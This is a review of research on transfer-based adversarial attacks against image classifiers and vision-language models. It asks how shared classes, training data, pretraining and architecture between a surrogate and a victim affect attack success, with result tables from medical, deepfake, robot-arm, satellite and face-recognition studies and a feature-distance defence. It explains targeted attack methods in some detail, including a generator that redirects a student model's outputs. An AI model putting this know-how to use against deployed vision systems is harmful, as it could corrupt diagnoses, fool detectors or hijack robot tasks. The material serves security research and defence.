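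A correlation also describes only a straight-line trend, and some of the results rose and fell. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy by 35 percentage points when the models shared half their classes and 75 percent of the images in those classes, a larger drop than at any neighbouring combination. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked better when the models shared no images than when they shared all of them. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these patterns.

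The two factors were also less independent than the design suggests, because the models could share images only within shared classes. Two models with two of 50 classes in common could share at most about 4 percent of their training data. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when two models learn from the same images under different labels.

### Unpredictable results at low overlap

The most consistent finding was that results varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes. In a more detailed experiment on part of ImageNet, the variation was high whenever the models shared 25 classes or fewer. A likely cause is that the shared classes were drawn at random and success was measured only on those classes. With only two shared classes, success depended heavily on whether the draw produced, for example, two breeds of dog or a dog and a ship.

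An attacker with one chance can't rely on the average when outcomes vary this much, so Richards and colleagues changed the attack to make it more predictable. At each of 250 steps, they randomly hid some of the surrogate's class scores and computed a change to the image, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the changes. This kept the attack from depending on one easy wrong class, such as a similar breed of dog, that the victim might not have.

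With this change, the number of shared classes barely affected attack success on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, but success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. Single runs on ImageNet showed the same general trend. Much of the earlier irregularity therefore probably came from wrong classes that the surrogate had and the victim lacked. Richards and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the lowest likely success rate by running the masked attack on two of their own models that share few classes and no images.

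A targeted attacker couldn't use random masking unchanged, because hiding the target class's score would remove the attack's objective. Hiding only the other classes' scores might work, but Richards and colleagues did not try it. The experiments with partly shared labels suggest that class overlap is likely to matter more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

### When adversarial training hurts the victim

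Richards and colleagues also applied adversarial training to both the surrogate and the victim on Mini-ImageNet. These victims lost less accuracy to the attack than ordinary victims did, but they were still less accurate under attack. This gap was smallest when the surrogate and victim shared all their classes and reached 5.9 percentage points when they shared few.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which could explain part of the gap. That loss of accuracy is less likely to explain why the gap grew as the models shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55). Richards and colleagues think the victim had learned to resist only the perturbations that its own classes produce, while a surrogate with other classes produces different ones. The proportion of shared images had almost no effect on the gap (a correlation of 0.01).

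The hardened surrogate may also have contributed. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and found that perturbations made on adversarially trained models transferred better than those made on standard ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports stronger transfer between two hardened classifiers, even with different architectures, but weak transfer if either model was ordinary. Since Richards and colleagues always hardened both models, their results don't show how well attacks made on an ordinary surrogate would transfer to a hardened victim.

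### Pretraining in three medical fields

Bortsova and colleagues varied pretraining, training data and architecture in three medical tasks. They trained separate models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. The models used either the Inception-v3 or the DenseNet-121 architecture, and started from either weights trained on ImageNet or random weights.

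They measured performance by AUC. In the two-class tasks, this is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a model that ranks every healthy image above every diseased one scores 0. An AUC far below 0.5 therefore shows that the attack pushed the victim model's predictions toward "healthy" for diseased images and toward "diseased" for healthy ones, rather than just making them random.

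The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The researchers also shuffled each perturbation's pixel values at random, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. The shuffled versions lowered AUC by no more than 0.01, so the size of the changes alone can't explain the results.

The table gives the victim's AUC, averaged over two attacks and both architectures. A lower AUC means a more successful attack. The surrogate and the victim were trained on the same medical images.

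| Architectures | Surrogate's start | Victim's start | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | | Random | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
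| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

When both eye models had the same architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet, the attack almost completely reversed the victim's ranking of the images. Because there are only two classes, this reversal gives the attacker the label they want for images of either class. An attack from a randomly initialised surrogate lowered the same victim's AUC only from 0.94 to 0.80, so the victim was especially vulnerable to a surrogate with the same pretraining, not simply easy to attack.

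Attacks on the tissue models, by contrast, worked better when both models had started from random weights. Pretraining did not improve these models' ordinary performance either. Across the three fields, the more pretraining improved a model, the more it helped attacks transfer. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models keep more of what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful for the new task. Three fields are too few to establish this, but it would explain why shared pretraining helps attacks transfer in some tasks and not others.

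### Different patients and smaller datasets

The same researchers then gave the surrogate images of different patients. All the models in this experiment started from random weights.

| Surrogate's training images | Architectures | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim's | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different patients | Same | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different patients, half as many images | Same | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
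| Same as the victim's | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different patients | Different | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different patients, half as many images | Different | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With the same architecture, switching to different patients raised the victim's AUC by 0.12 for eyes, 0.08 for chests and 0.26 for tissue, even though both sets of patients came from the same source and the task had not changed. With different architectures, the switch raised it by 0.11 for eyes but only 0.01 for chests and 0.03 for tissue. An attacker whose model differs in architecture from the victim's may therefore gain little from having the victim's training data.

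For eye images, halving the surrogate's training data weakened the attack more than training it on different patients did. Comparisons of shared and unshared data can therefore be misleading if the attacker's dataset is also smaller. Richards and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all their training sets the same size.

In the experiment closest to ordinary transfer learning, the victim was trained on a tenth of the images from one group of patients, and the surrogate on all the images from the other group. For eyes, the victim had about 3,900 training images. When both models had the same architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet, the attack lowered the victim's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. With different architectures, it still fell to 0.45. When both models started from random weights, AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but that victim was already close to guessing and had little performance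 to lose.

A fairer comparison for eye images is with the larger randomly initialised victim, whose AUC before the attack was 0.86, close to the small pretrained victim's 0.88. The attack lowered the larger victim's AUC to 0.44 when the surrogate had the same architecture and training images. So the attack did more damage with shared pretraining but no shared patients than with shared patients but no shared pretraining. The X-ray results showed the opposite, with AUC falling only from 0.69 to 0.58 for the small pretrained victim but from 0.75 to 0.48 for the larger victim without pretraining. The victims' training sets also differed in size in these comparisons.

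Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of critical medical systems consider avoiding pretraining and public datasets if performance doesn't suffer much. But it may suffer a lot when a developer has little data. The small eye model's AUC was 0.27 lower without pretraining, which would make the model nearly useless even without an attack.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces. They retrained every layer after the pretraining. The attacker always tried to make a manipulated face pass as authentic, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They counted only images that the victim detector had classified correctly before the attack.

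To isolate each factor, the experiments compared pairs of detectors that matched in the other factors. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each factor added to the success rate of each of two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT looks for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts and noise, and that pushes the image some distance past the boundary between the classes.

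| What surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Only the broad family of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Sharing any of these factors helped both attacks, but architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit different similarities between models. A perturbation that survives rotation and noise may have to use broader visual patterns, which models are more likely to learn from their data than to get from their architecture, but the experiments did not test this.

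The experiment probably underestimates the effect of training data, because all the detectors trained on the same authentic faces and only the manipulated faces differed. The researchers also trained each detector just once, so the results don't show how much detectors trained the same way would differ by chance.

Transfer depended far more on whether two detectors had the same pretraining than on how similar that pretraining was to deepfake detection. Face recognition is closer to deepfake detection than classifying ImageNet's objects and animals is, but this had only a small effect. CW-EOT attacks had an average success rate of 33 percent between detectors pretrained on faces and 27 percent between those pretrained on ImageNet. For AutoAttack, the average was 12 percent in both groups. Between detectors with different pretraining, no average exceeded 12 percent.

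Attacks made with a single surrogate chosen without regard to these factors succeeded on average only 7.21 percent of the time for AutoAttack and 19.52 percent for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues also calculated the percentage of images for which at least one surrogate produced a successful attack on each victim, using either method. The average was 64.48 percent, even after they excluded surrogates that had the victim's architecture or all of its manipulated training images. This is an upper limit, because a real attacker would not know in advance which surrogate would work for which image.

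### Fine-tuning from the attacker's own model

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* is closer to the relationship between teacher and student. It compares three ways of training two models, A and B, before an attacker uses A to attack B:

- Both models start from separate random weights.
- Both start from a third model, C, and then train on different datasets.
- B starts from A's finished weights, which makes A the teacher and B the student.

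In one test, A learned handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, B learned them from the similar USPS dataset, and C learned from photographs of house numbers. B had only 74 training images. Under attacks with a perturbation budget equivalent to 16/255, the independent B stayed more than 80 percent accurate. The B that shared a starting point with A was 70.59 percent accurate, and the B fine-tuned from A was 17.53 percent accurate. With so few images, fine-tuning may have changed A's weights very little, so this is close to the best case for an attacker.

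The large difference between the two related pairs makes sense given how far the models move. Only B's training separates the two models when B starts from A, whereas both models move away from C, each in its own direction, when they start from C.

At that budget, images made on A fooled the fine-tuned B more often than images made directly on B. The attack took only one step, in the direction that initially increased the error fastest, so a stronger attack on B might well have reversed this result.

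A shared starting point did not always make attacks transfer better. In one experiment, A learned from house numbers, B from synthetic coloured digits and C from MNIST. Attacks transferred less well when A and B started from C than when they were trained independently, by a measure that adjusts for how vulnerable B is to direct attack. The paper suggests that MNIST's handwritten digits were too different from the other two datasets. Like the tissue models, these networks may have kept little from their pretraining.

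The paper also tested domain shift by changing the teacher's dataset. The student always learned MNIST from 600 images, while the teacher learned from 5,000 images of either USPS digits, which are handwritten like MNIST's, or house numbers. Attacks from the USPS teacher transferred better. Because both teachers had the same ten labels and the same number of images, this is fairly direct evidence that similar inputs make a student easier to attack from its teacher, but it comes from only two teachers. The student probably also had to change less when it started from the USPS teacher, so similar inputs may have helped the attacks by keeping the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

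All these models had the same ten digits as outputs, so a targeted attack on the output layer would have been possible. Because the paper reports only accuracy, it's unclear whether an attacker could have made a model classify a 3 as an 8.

### Shared data and shared starting weights

Two models trained on shared data are more likely to respond to the same patterns. If the attacker has the pretrained weights that the victim model started from, the attacker can compute exactly the same features as the victim in any layers the developer freezes.

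Models with "shared pretraining" may share their starting weights or only what they learned from the pretraining data. Two DenseNet-121 models can start from the same ImageNet weights, but a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 can't, because their layers have different shapes, so they share only what they learned from ImageNet.

The medical results give a rough idea of how much each contributes. For chest X-rays, pretraining both models lowered the victim's AUC under attack by 0.17 when the architectures matched and by 0.14 when they differed. For eye images, the reductions were 0.44 and 0.31, though the first may understate the effect because AUC can't fall below zero. Most of the effect remained when the architectures differed and the models shared no starting weights. The deepfake experiments are consistent with this, since about 86 percent of the comparisons behind the pretraining effect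 were between different architectures.

Models fine-tuned from ImageNet pretraining seem to inherit its vulnerability to small perturbations. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) attribute this vulnerability to non-robust features carried over from pretraining. These are patterns that help a model classify ordinary images but that small perturbations can easily change.

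These comparisons may understate the value of shared weights, because the attacks on the medical models, detectors and digit classifiers all worked through the surrogate's output rather than matching features at a layer the victim had copied. The researchers also did not freeze most of the layers, and freezing made a large difference among the face and flower students.

Arakelyan and colleagues found that an attack made directly on a teacher's features did at least as well, on average, as one made on a near-copy of the student. Like the student, the near-copy started from the teacher's weights, and it differed from the student only in batch size (the number of images processed in each training step). The comparison therefore shows that an attacker who has the teacher gains little from building such a copy, but it doesn't show what the attacker would lose without the teacher's weights.

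A cleaner experiment would pretrain two networks of the same architecture on ImageNet from different random weights. Researchers could then fine-tune victims from each network and attack them with a surrogate fine-tuned from the first. Any difference in success between the two groups of victims would be due to shared pretrained weights, since the architecture and training data would be the same.

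The images an attacker uses to construct a perturbation are another kind of data, and they seem to matter less. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes perturbations that work on many images and many versions of CLIP. Their average success rate over eight classification datasets was 69.2 percent when they were built from ImageNet photographs and 65.4 percent when they were built from MSCOCO photographs, and the choice of surrogate models made a bigger difference.

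### A targeted attack between related robot models

The only targeted test here with more than two possible outcomes comes from robotics. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm, trying to make the arm carry out a different task from the one the user requested. The attack succeeded 48.05 percent of the time on the version of the MolmoAct model it was made for and 18.39 percent of the time on another version from the same family. Random noise succeeded about 1 percent of the time on the first version.

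Huang and colleagues made the attack on a fine-tuned version of a pretrained model and tried it on the pretrained model itself, so it passed from student to teacher, the reverse of the usual direction. An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task, so some attacks may have failed because the pretrained model was less skilled at such tasks. Even so, the attacker kept some control over the robot's behaviour despite the differences fine-tuning had made between the two models.

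A second test, on the InstructVLA model, kept the task the same but also gave the victim information about the robot's current state, which the attacker's model lacked. The attack's success rate fell from 33.10 to 9.20 percent.

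## Tests on datasets the attacker has not seen

In most of the controlled experiments, the attacker's model shared some of the victim's classes or training images. An attacker facing a private student may have neither. Such an attacker can target an example image instead of a class, as Wang and colleagues did when they attacked the face student.

### Using an image as the target

In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) argue that attackers can usually find such an image. For example, someone who wants to impersonate a user of a face recognition system knows who that user is and can get a photograph. The photograph doesn't have to come from the system's training data, because a useful system must recognise new photographs of its users.

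An attacker with an example image doesn't need the teacher and student to share a label, but the attack still depends on shared features. An attacker who has the student's frozen layers has those features, while one using a separately trained model has no guarantee that the student responds to the same details of the image.

The attacker may also not know which class the altered image will receive, because the attack makes the student classify it the same way as the target image, whether or not that class is correct. Lei and colleagues tested this by using animal photographs as targets for a student that classified CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time with a dog and 99.8 percent with a horse, which are both CIFAR-10 classes. It also succeeded 98 percent of the time with a spider, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, because the student gave the altered images the same class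 it had given the spider.

### An untargeted forerunner

Lei and colleagues attacked encoders, which are teachers without an output layer. Earlier attacks on encoders were untargeted. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, made a single perturbation that could be added to any image to make an encoder's first layer respond as strongly as possible. They tested it on students fine-tuned on ten datasets, including cars, pets, textures and house numbers.

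The average error rates were 72.2 and 77.8 percent for students of two ResNet encoders and 95.3 percent for students of a vision transformer. These figures include mistakes the students would have made without the attack. Error rates also varied widely between datasets. With the larger ResNet, the rate was 95 percent on pets and only 11 percent on house numbers.

Ban and Dong attacked the first layer because fine-tuning changes early layers least. This works for an attack that only has to disrupt the features, but targeted attacks on early layers mostly failed against the face student.

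### Ten encoders and three datasets

Lei and colleagues' Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack uses a second network, called a generator, to produce a different perturbation for each image. It has three steps:

1. The attacker downloads the encoder E and computes the features of the target image x_t.
2. The attacker trains the generator G on their own images. For each image x, training reduces 2 · ‖E(x + G(x)) − E(x_t)‖₂ + ‖G(x)‖₂. The first term measures how far the altered image's features are from the target's, and the second measures how much the image has changed.
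3. The attacker runs new images through the trained generator, which alters each one in a single pass.

The researchers used ten ResNet18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. With these encoders frozen, they trained students to classify images from CIFAR-10, STL-10 or Animals-10, which have ten classes each. The attacker's images came from one of the same three datasets, while the altered images always came from the student's dataset. The table gives the targeted success rate, averaged over the ten encoders.

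| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 student | STL-10 student | Animals-10 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

The baseline rate for an attack with no effect is about 10 percent, but only about 6.5 percent on Animals-10, where the target class was less common.

The last column gives the clearest comparison because only the attacker's images change. The success rate rose from 60.8 to 88.6 to 97.7 percent as those images became more like the student's. It rose at both steps for all ten encoders.

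Image quality is a likely cause of the difference between the first two rates. CIFAR-10's images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10's are 96, and a generator trained on small, blurred images may not learn to alter sharper ones well. Labels can't explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have nine of their ten classes in common, and both share cats, dogs and horses with Animals-10.

The encoder's training data seems to have mattered less than the attacker's images. When the attacker had images from the student's dataset, attacks on STL-10 and Animals-10 students succeeded about 95 and 98 percent of the time, although the encoders were trained only on CIFAR-10. CLIP, which was trained on a much broader collection of images, showed the same pattern. Attacks on its Animals-10 student succeeded 67.7 percent of the time with CIFAR-10 images, 97.2 percent with STL-10 images and 99.4 percent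 with Animals-10 images.

The attacker's training images matter here because the generator has to work on images it has not seen. Wang and colleagues' attacker adjusted each picture directly and so needed no training images. An attacker with time to do the same could probably avoid much of the loss in the Animals-10 column, since they always have the picture they want to alter.

The success rate was also close to the 60.8 percent average for only a few of the encoders. It ranged from 21.2 percent for MoCo v3 to 98.3 percent for SupCon, and was below 40 percent for four encoders and above 95 percent for three. With Animals-10 images, the lowest rate was 86.5 percent. The encoders had the same design and training data, so the training method alone can greatly affect how well a generator carries over to new images.

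A targeted attack on a student seems to require a different perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one perturbation for all images, as in Ban and Dong's attack, the average success rate across seven encoders fell from nearly 100 percent to 34.9 percent on CIFAR-10, 76.1 percent on STL-10 and 9.1 percent on Animals-10.

These are favourable conditions for an attacker. All three datasets contain everyday photographs with overlapping subjects, sorted into only ten broad classes.

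### Fine-tuned and unknown encoders

Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned six of the encoders on STL-10 before attacking the students. Five of the six students still gave the target class more than 99 percent of the time on average. The exception was the student of the ReSSL encoder. With CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate against this student fell from 98.9 percent when the encoder was frozen to 70.7 percent after fine-tuning, but with Animals-10 images it fell only from 100 to 97.1 percent.

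Lei and colleagues attribute the high rates to fine-tuning that barely changed the encoders' weights, so the results don't show what longer or more aggressive fine-tuning would do. They also left BYOL, W-MSE and MoCo v3 out of this test. Those three encoders had been the hardest to attack when the student kept its encoder frozen and learned STL-10 while the attacker had CIFAR-10 images.

In another test, the attacker trained the generator on one encoder and attacked a student of a different one. The two encoders had the same design and were both trained on CIFAR-10, the student's dataset, but they didn't share weights. Across the 32 pairs, the targeted success rate averaged 73 percent and ranged from 3.6 to 99.9 percent. The attack from SwAV to VIbCReg did worse than chance, while the attack from SimCLR to SwAV almost always succeeded. An attacker without the student's encoder may therefore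 still succeed, but not reliably.

### The charge of data leakage

Gonçalves and colleagues wanted to test a harder case, in which the attacker has neither the victim's weights nor its training data. They argue that earlier targeted attacks described as "cross-domain" did not test this case, because the attackers trained their generators on unrelated images, such as paintings, but used a surrogate already trained on the victim's dataset. Gonçalves and colleagues call this data leakage, because a real attacker would not have a private dataset or a model trained on it.

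The charge fits one of the papers they criticise. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, attacked ImageNet models using surrogates also trained on ImageNet. For each target class, they used 1,300 images from ImageNet's training set. In the version that used paintings, the paintings replaced only the images being altered during training. The paper states openly that the attacker has images of the target class, so the dispute is about how realistic the test is.

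Using paintings instead of ImageNet photographs made little difference. The published rates for separately trained victims average 57.9 percent with paintings and 59.3 percent with photographs. The subject of the attacker's images may therefore matter little if the surrogate and target images come from the victim's dataset. This also fits the idea that low resolution weakened the generators Lei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 more than subject matter did.

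Another criticised paper, *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), includes one test that avoids the problem, although the attack was untargeted. In that test, the surrogate was trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the victims classified ImageNet photographs. At a budget of 16/255, a generator trained on comics changed a ResNet50 victim's prediction for 51.8 percent of images, compared with 34.5 percent for a generator trained on X-rays and 25.8 percent for random noise.

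Inkawhich and colleagues made targeted attacks from ImageNet to Places365, although they needed the victim model's outputs on ordinary images. Gonçalves and colleagues overlook this work when they say that only untargeted attacks had previously been possible across datasets.

### Birds, aircraft and cars

The attack that Gonçalves and colleagues propose, CD-MTA, uses a generator that takes two images, one to alter and one as the target. It can aim at a new target image without retraining. During training, it tries to make the altered image's features at a middle layer of the surrogate point in the same direction as the target's, by reducing

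1 − cos(f(x′), f(x_t)).

The value is 0 when the features point in the same direction. A second term favors altered images in which the generator's own encoder detects the target's features.

CD-MTA compares the features of two images position by position, which is difficult when their layouts differ. A bird's head might be at the top left of one and the bottom right of the other. Earlier attacks avoided this problem by averaging over positions or by training a small classifier on many images of the target class. CD-MTA's generator takes the target image as input and retains the positions of its features, so it can place its changes in the same positions.

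The researchers trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the remaining 800 and on seven other datasets, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows only ResNet50 victims, which makes the comparison between datasets fairer.

| Victim's task | Classes | Random answers | VGG19 surrogate | DenseNet121 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 800 new targets | 1,000 | 0.1% | 30.0% | 44.1% |
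| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 6.3% | 12.8% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 12.4% |

The rates for birds, aircraft and cars ranged from 4.8 to 21.1 percent across all surrogates and victims. These rates are low but far above chance, so the attack directed some answers toward the target.

The generator had not seen the 800 ImageNet classes, but the surrogate and the victim had both learned all 1,000, so the two models still shared training data in this test. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that a rival attack, GAKer, benefits from a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, but their own generator also learned from such a surrogate.

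The much lower rates on the other datasets are consistent with shared training data helping the attacker, even when the attack does not use labels. Similar classes may also contribute, since a perturbation that makes a picture look like a sparrow can easily produce the wrong species.

The victims may have been pretrained on ImageNet. Bird, aircraft and car datasets are small, so developers commonly train classifiers on them by fine-tuning ImageNet models. If so, the victims shared some pretraining data with the surrogate, and the rates for fully unrelated models could be even lower.

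Causing errors on such tasks is much easier. *NAT* (2025) reports an untargeted attack that used a generator trained on a different dataset against bird, aircraft and car classifiers with the same three designs. The attack lowered average accuracy from 90.8 to 40.9 percent with one attempt per image, and to 12.4 percent when the attacker could make 40.

### Results near the baseline

CD-MTA did worse against victims trained on datasets of small images. The rates below cover the three surrogates.

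| Victim's data | Random answers | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 2.9–4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.0–13.1% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 5.8–6.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10% | 15.7–19.3% |

The source and target images always came from different classes, so an attack with no effect would score close to zero. But an attack that made a ten-class victim misclassify every image, without directing the errors, would still match the target about one time in nine, or 11.1 percent. Two of the three CIFAR-10 results were close to or below that figure, and the highest was two points above it. Undirected errors on 52 to 60 percent of images would produce the STL-10 rates. Only the SVHN rates clearly show that the attacker had some control over a ten-class victim.

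The order of the results doesn't fit a simple effect of domain shift. STL-10's labelled images originally came from ImageNet, yet the attack did worst there relative to chance. Among the ten-class tasks, it did best on house numbers, which look least like ImageNet photographs. The victim models also differed in design and accuracy, so the results don't show that a large domain shift helps an attacker.

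The two earlier attacks tested for comparison, CGNC and GAKer, did even worse on most of these tasks. CGNC, which specifies the target class with a text description, scored about 0.5 percent on birds and 10 percent on CIFAR-10, as it would if the victim's predictions didn't depend on the target. Gonçalves and colleagues suspected that the older generators had overfit to the 200 ImageNet classes in their training data. To test this, they targeted only the other 800 classes and checked which classes the victims wrongly predicted. About 30 percent of the errors caused by CGNC and GAKer fell in the 200 training classes, compared with about 20 percent for random noise. CD-MTA's share was close to that of noise.

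A different surrogate might do much better. The CLIP-based attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* had far higher success rates on five CIFAR-100 classes than CD-MTA's average over all 100. CLIP's broad training data may make its features more useful on datasets the attacker hasn't seen. Training CD-MTA's generator on three surrogates together improved its results by about 10 points on new ImageNet classes but only 4 or 5 on birds, aircraft and cars.

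### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested CIFAR-10 victims. Lei and colleagues' attack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time when the attacker had the same encoder as the student, and 73 percent on average when the attacker had a different encoder with the same design and training data. CD-MTA, which used a surrogate with different weights, trained on ImageNet, succeeded only 9 to 13 percent of the time.

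The main reason is probably that Lei and colleagues attacked the student's own encoder. Their generator can lower the feature distance that determines the student's answer, while CD-MTA lowers a distance in the surrogate, which works only if the victim's features change in a similar way. The drop from nearly 100 to 73 percent supports this explanation, because the main change was to the encoder's weights. The further drop to about 10 percent can't be attributed to training data alone, since the attack and the victim changed too.

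CD-MTA also had a harder task, because one generator had to handle any target image, whereas Lei and colleagues trained a separate generator for each. The perturbations may also have differed in size, because Lei and colleagues controlled visibility partly through a penalty. When they weighted feature matching more heavily relative to that penalty, the attack succeeded more often but the changes became noticeable.

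### Satellite images

The best evidence that targeted attacks can work on images unlike everyday photographs comes from tests on aerial and satellite images. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. They altered each image so that a model would instead describe a target image showing a different type of land. They used five versions of CLIP as surrogates. Over 300 steps, they adjusted each image directly, within a budget of 16/255, to match both the overall features of the target image and those of small patches within it.

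An attack counted as successful if a language model gave the descriptions of the altered and target images a similarity score above 0.5. None of the unaltered images met this standard. In tests between two datasets, in both directions, the attack succeeded 81.9 percent of the time on average against three general models with public weights, and 72.6 percent of the time against GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for such images. Specialisation therefore gave only modest protection, even though CLIP is a general model.

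These rates aren't comparable with those for classifiers, because a description can be similar to the target's without matching it in every detail. Some of the victims also closely resembled the surrogates. GeoChat, for example, uses a CLIP image encoder with the same ViT-L/14 design as one surrogate. But an older attack that used only that surrogate succeeded on GeoChat 11.0 and 20.8 percent of the time in the two directions. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, as the surrogate instead, it succeeded 16.0 and 15.4 percent of the time, so the matching design gave no consistent advantage.

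The choice of attack mattered much more than whether a model specialised in satellite images. On GeoChat, the success rates of the nine attacks that used all five surrogates ranged from under 3 percent to 75 percent. A low success rate under domain shift may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a hard task.

*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the relationship between teacher and student, though its attack is untargeted. The researchers built satellite-image students from ImageNet teachers by retraining only the last one to three layers. The attacker knew the teacher but had no satellite images. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to make perturbations that pushed 12 of the teacher's features far above their normal values, then added these perturbations to satellite images.

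On a task with 21 types of land use, the students' accuracy fell from more than 90 percent to between 11 and 28 percent. The domain shift did not protect them, either between the teacher's data and the student's or between the attacker's images and the student's. The results for one ResNet50 student show how much the exact teacher mattered:

| Teacher used to make the attack | Student's accuracy |
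|---|---|
| No attack | 94.5% |
| ResNet50 (the student's own) | 14.4% |
| ResNet18 | 39.0% |
| VGG19 | 61.0% |
| VGG11 | 64.2% |

All four teachers were trained on ImageNet, so the differences come from the networks' designs and weights. As in Rezaei and Liu's attack, the attacker can't choose the predicted class.

### Medical images

Recent studies of attacks on medical models count any wrong diagnosis as a success, even if the attacker did not choose it. *When Background Matters* (2026) tests one such attack on medical vision-language models with 100 chest X-rays. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on one of the models.

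*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) uses a setup closer to ordinary transfer learning, because each student adds a new linear output layer to a frozen encoder for microscope images. The researchers made a perturbation with one encoder and tested it on students built on that encoder and six others, and accuracy dropped substantially. Lei and colleagues' method would suit a targeted test on these students, since the attacker would need only the public encoder, some tissue images to train the generator and one example of the diagnosis to imitate.

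## Studies that measure or change the similarity of internal features

Two students with different tasks usually also differ in their labels, their images and the number of layers they keep frozen, so it is hard to tell which difference affects an attack's success. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing how closely the student's features resemble the teacher's. If attacks then succeed less often, a difference in tasks can't be the reason. Some defences make the student's features less like the teacher's, while distillation can make them more alike.

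### Pushing a student away from its teacher

Wang and colleagues start their defence with a finished student, such as the face student with its 15 frozen layers. They unfreeze every layer and train the student again on the same photographs, with one added requirement. If S_K(x) stands for the student's features at the last copied layer, as T_K(x) does for the teacher's, training solves

minimise the classification error subject to Σ ‖|W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x))‖₂ > D.

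The sum runs over all the training images, D is a threshold that the developer chooses, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. |W| contains the importance of each feature, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the next layer. For example, a feature with two such weights, 0.5 and −0.3, has an importance of 0.8. If its value is 2 in the teacher and 5 in the student, the difference of 3 is multiplied by 0.8 and counts as 2.4. Features that the student barely uses therefore add little to the distance.

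| Student | Accuracy | Targeted success rate | Error rate, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, before | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, after | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, before | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, after | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

(In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues give 95.9 percent as the targeted success rate on the undefended iris student.)

The defence lowered the face student's accuracy by about three points and raised the iris student's. Results for traffic signs resembled those for faces. The drift bound predicts that this kind of defence will weaken attacks, because it guarantees their success only while the student's features stay close to the teacher's. Attacks on earlier layers of the face student did even worse than attacks on the last copied layer, so the attacker could not get around the defence by matching an earlier layer.

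The defence reduced the success of targeted attacks far more than that of untargeted ones. The attacker could still make the face student give a wrong answer nine times out of ten, but could choose that answer only 30.87 percent of the time. The students still kept some resemblance to their teachers, since targeted attacks succeeded well above chance. The face student's 30.87 percent is about 20 times what random answers would score with 65 people, and the iris student's 12.6 percent is about 126 times the baseline for 1,000 irises.

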